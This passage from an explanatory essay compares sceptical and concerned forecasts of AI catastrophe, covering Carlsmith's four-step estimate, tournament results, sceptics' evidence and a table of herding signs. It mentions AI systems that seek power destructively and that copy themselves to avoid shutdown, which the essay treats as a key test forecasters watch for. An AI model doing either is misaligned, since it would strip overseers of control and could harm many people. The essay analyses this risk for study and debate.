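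Sceptics also object that the argument for catastrophe has many steps, none of which anyone can test by waiting a year or two. Hadshar cites an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that has four:

- people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act, at an affordable cost (65%)
- they will have strong incentives to do so (80%)
- it will be much harder to make such systems safe than to make them merely attractive to use (40%)
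- some systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as over $1 trillion (65%)

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps hold. Multiplied together, they give about 14%, while a sceptic who halves each one gets less than 1%. Two careful people can therefore reach very different estimates without either having followed a crowd. A chain like this can also understate the danger, because it leaves out every other route to disaster.

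### What sceptics argue now

The sceptics in the 2023 project explained their low estimates by saying that the world usually changes slowly, that AI might lack the physical abilities to do great harm, and that killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced system. Forecasters in the tournament had also made this last point, arguing that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in very remote places. This is a good argument against extinction, but a weaker one against the death of a tenth of humanity or a permanent loss of control, neither of which requires finding everyone.

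These sceptics also named evidence that would change their minds. One of the most important questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The concerned experts said they would worry less if nobody found this. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned experts a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects such as a major fall in population or very low well-being.

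Other sceptics emphasise what AI still cannot do. According to The Decoder, a panel of 24 researchers assembled by AAAI (2025) found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not keep learning from experience and lacked a proper memory of past events. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* records a conversation between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, one of whom likes to play rock-paper-scissors with new chatbots. The chatbot loses every time because it announces its move first, but when asked why it lost, it suggests that its opponent is good at reading robot minds.

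Examples like this can go out of date quickly. The editors of that conversation had to add a note that a newer image-generation technique no longer had one of the flaws discussed, though they maintained that the broader problem remained. If sceptics replace every repaired flaw with another and never lower their confidence, they are explaining away contrary evidence. It would be unfair to accuse them of this if they say in advance which abilities would persuade them, as the 2023 group did.

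In its November 2026 report, the panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study concluded that making AI systems larger was reaching its limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, and most forecasters expected that. But an industry can lose money while its products improve, and AI beat most forecasts of its abilities in the 18 months before the report. The economic evidence is a reason to doubt predictions of sudden upheaval, but we can learn little from it about whether a much more capable system would be safe.

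### Concern and dismissal side by side

AI researchers in general are moderately concerned and clearly show none of the seven signs. The comparison below is between safety researchers, who are often much more worried, and two groups who have played down the risk.

| Sign | Safety researchers | Panels of 2009 and 2016 | Superforecasters since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few independent sources | Present | Present | Disputed |
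| Confidence without new evidence | Unknown | Disputed | Absent |
| Contrary evidence explained away | Unknown | Absent | Unknown |
| Dissent penalised | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown |
| A shared model | Present | Present | Present |
| Misses not counted | Unknown | Disputed | Absent |
| Endorsement rewarded | Present | Present | Absent |

The shared model differs from group to group. Many safety researchers rely on instrumental convergence, the panels thought of AI as specialised tools, and the sceptical superforecasters assumed that the world changes slowly.

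The three signs of herding present among safety researchers are also present in the panels, so a reader cannot use them to decide which side to believe. Of the three groups, superforecasters show the fewest signs of herding, yet they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.
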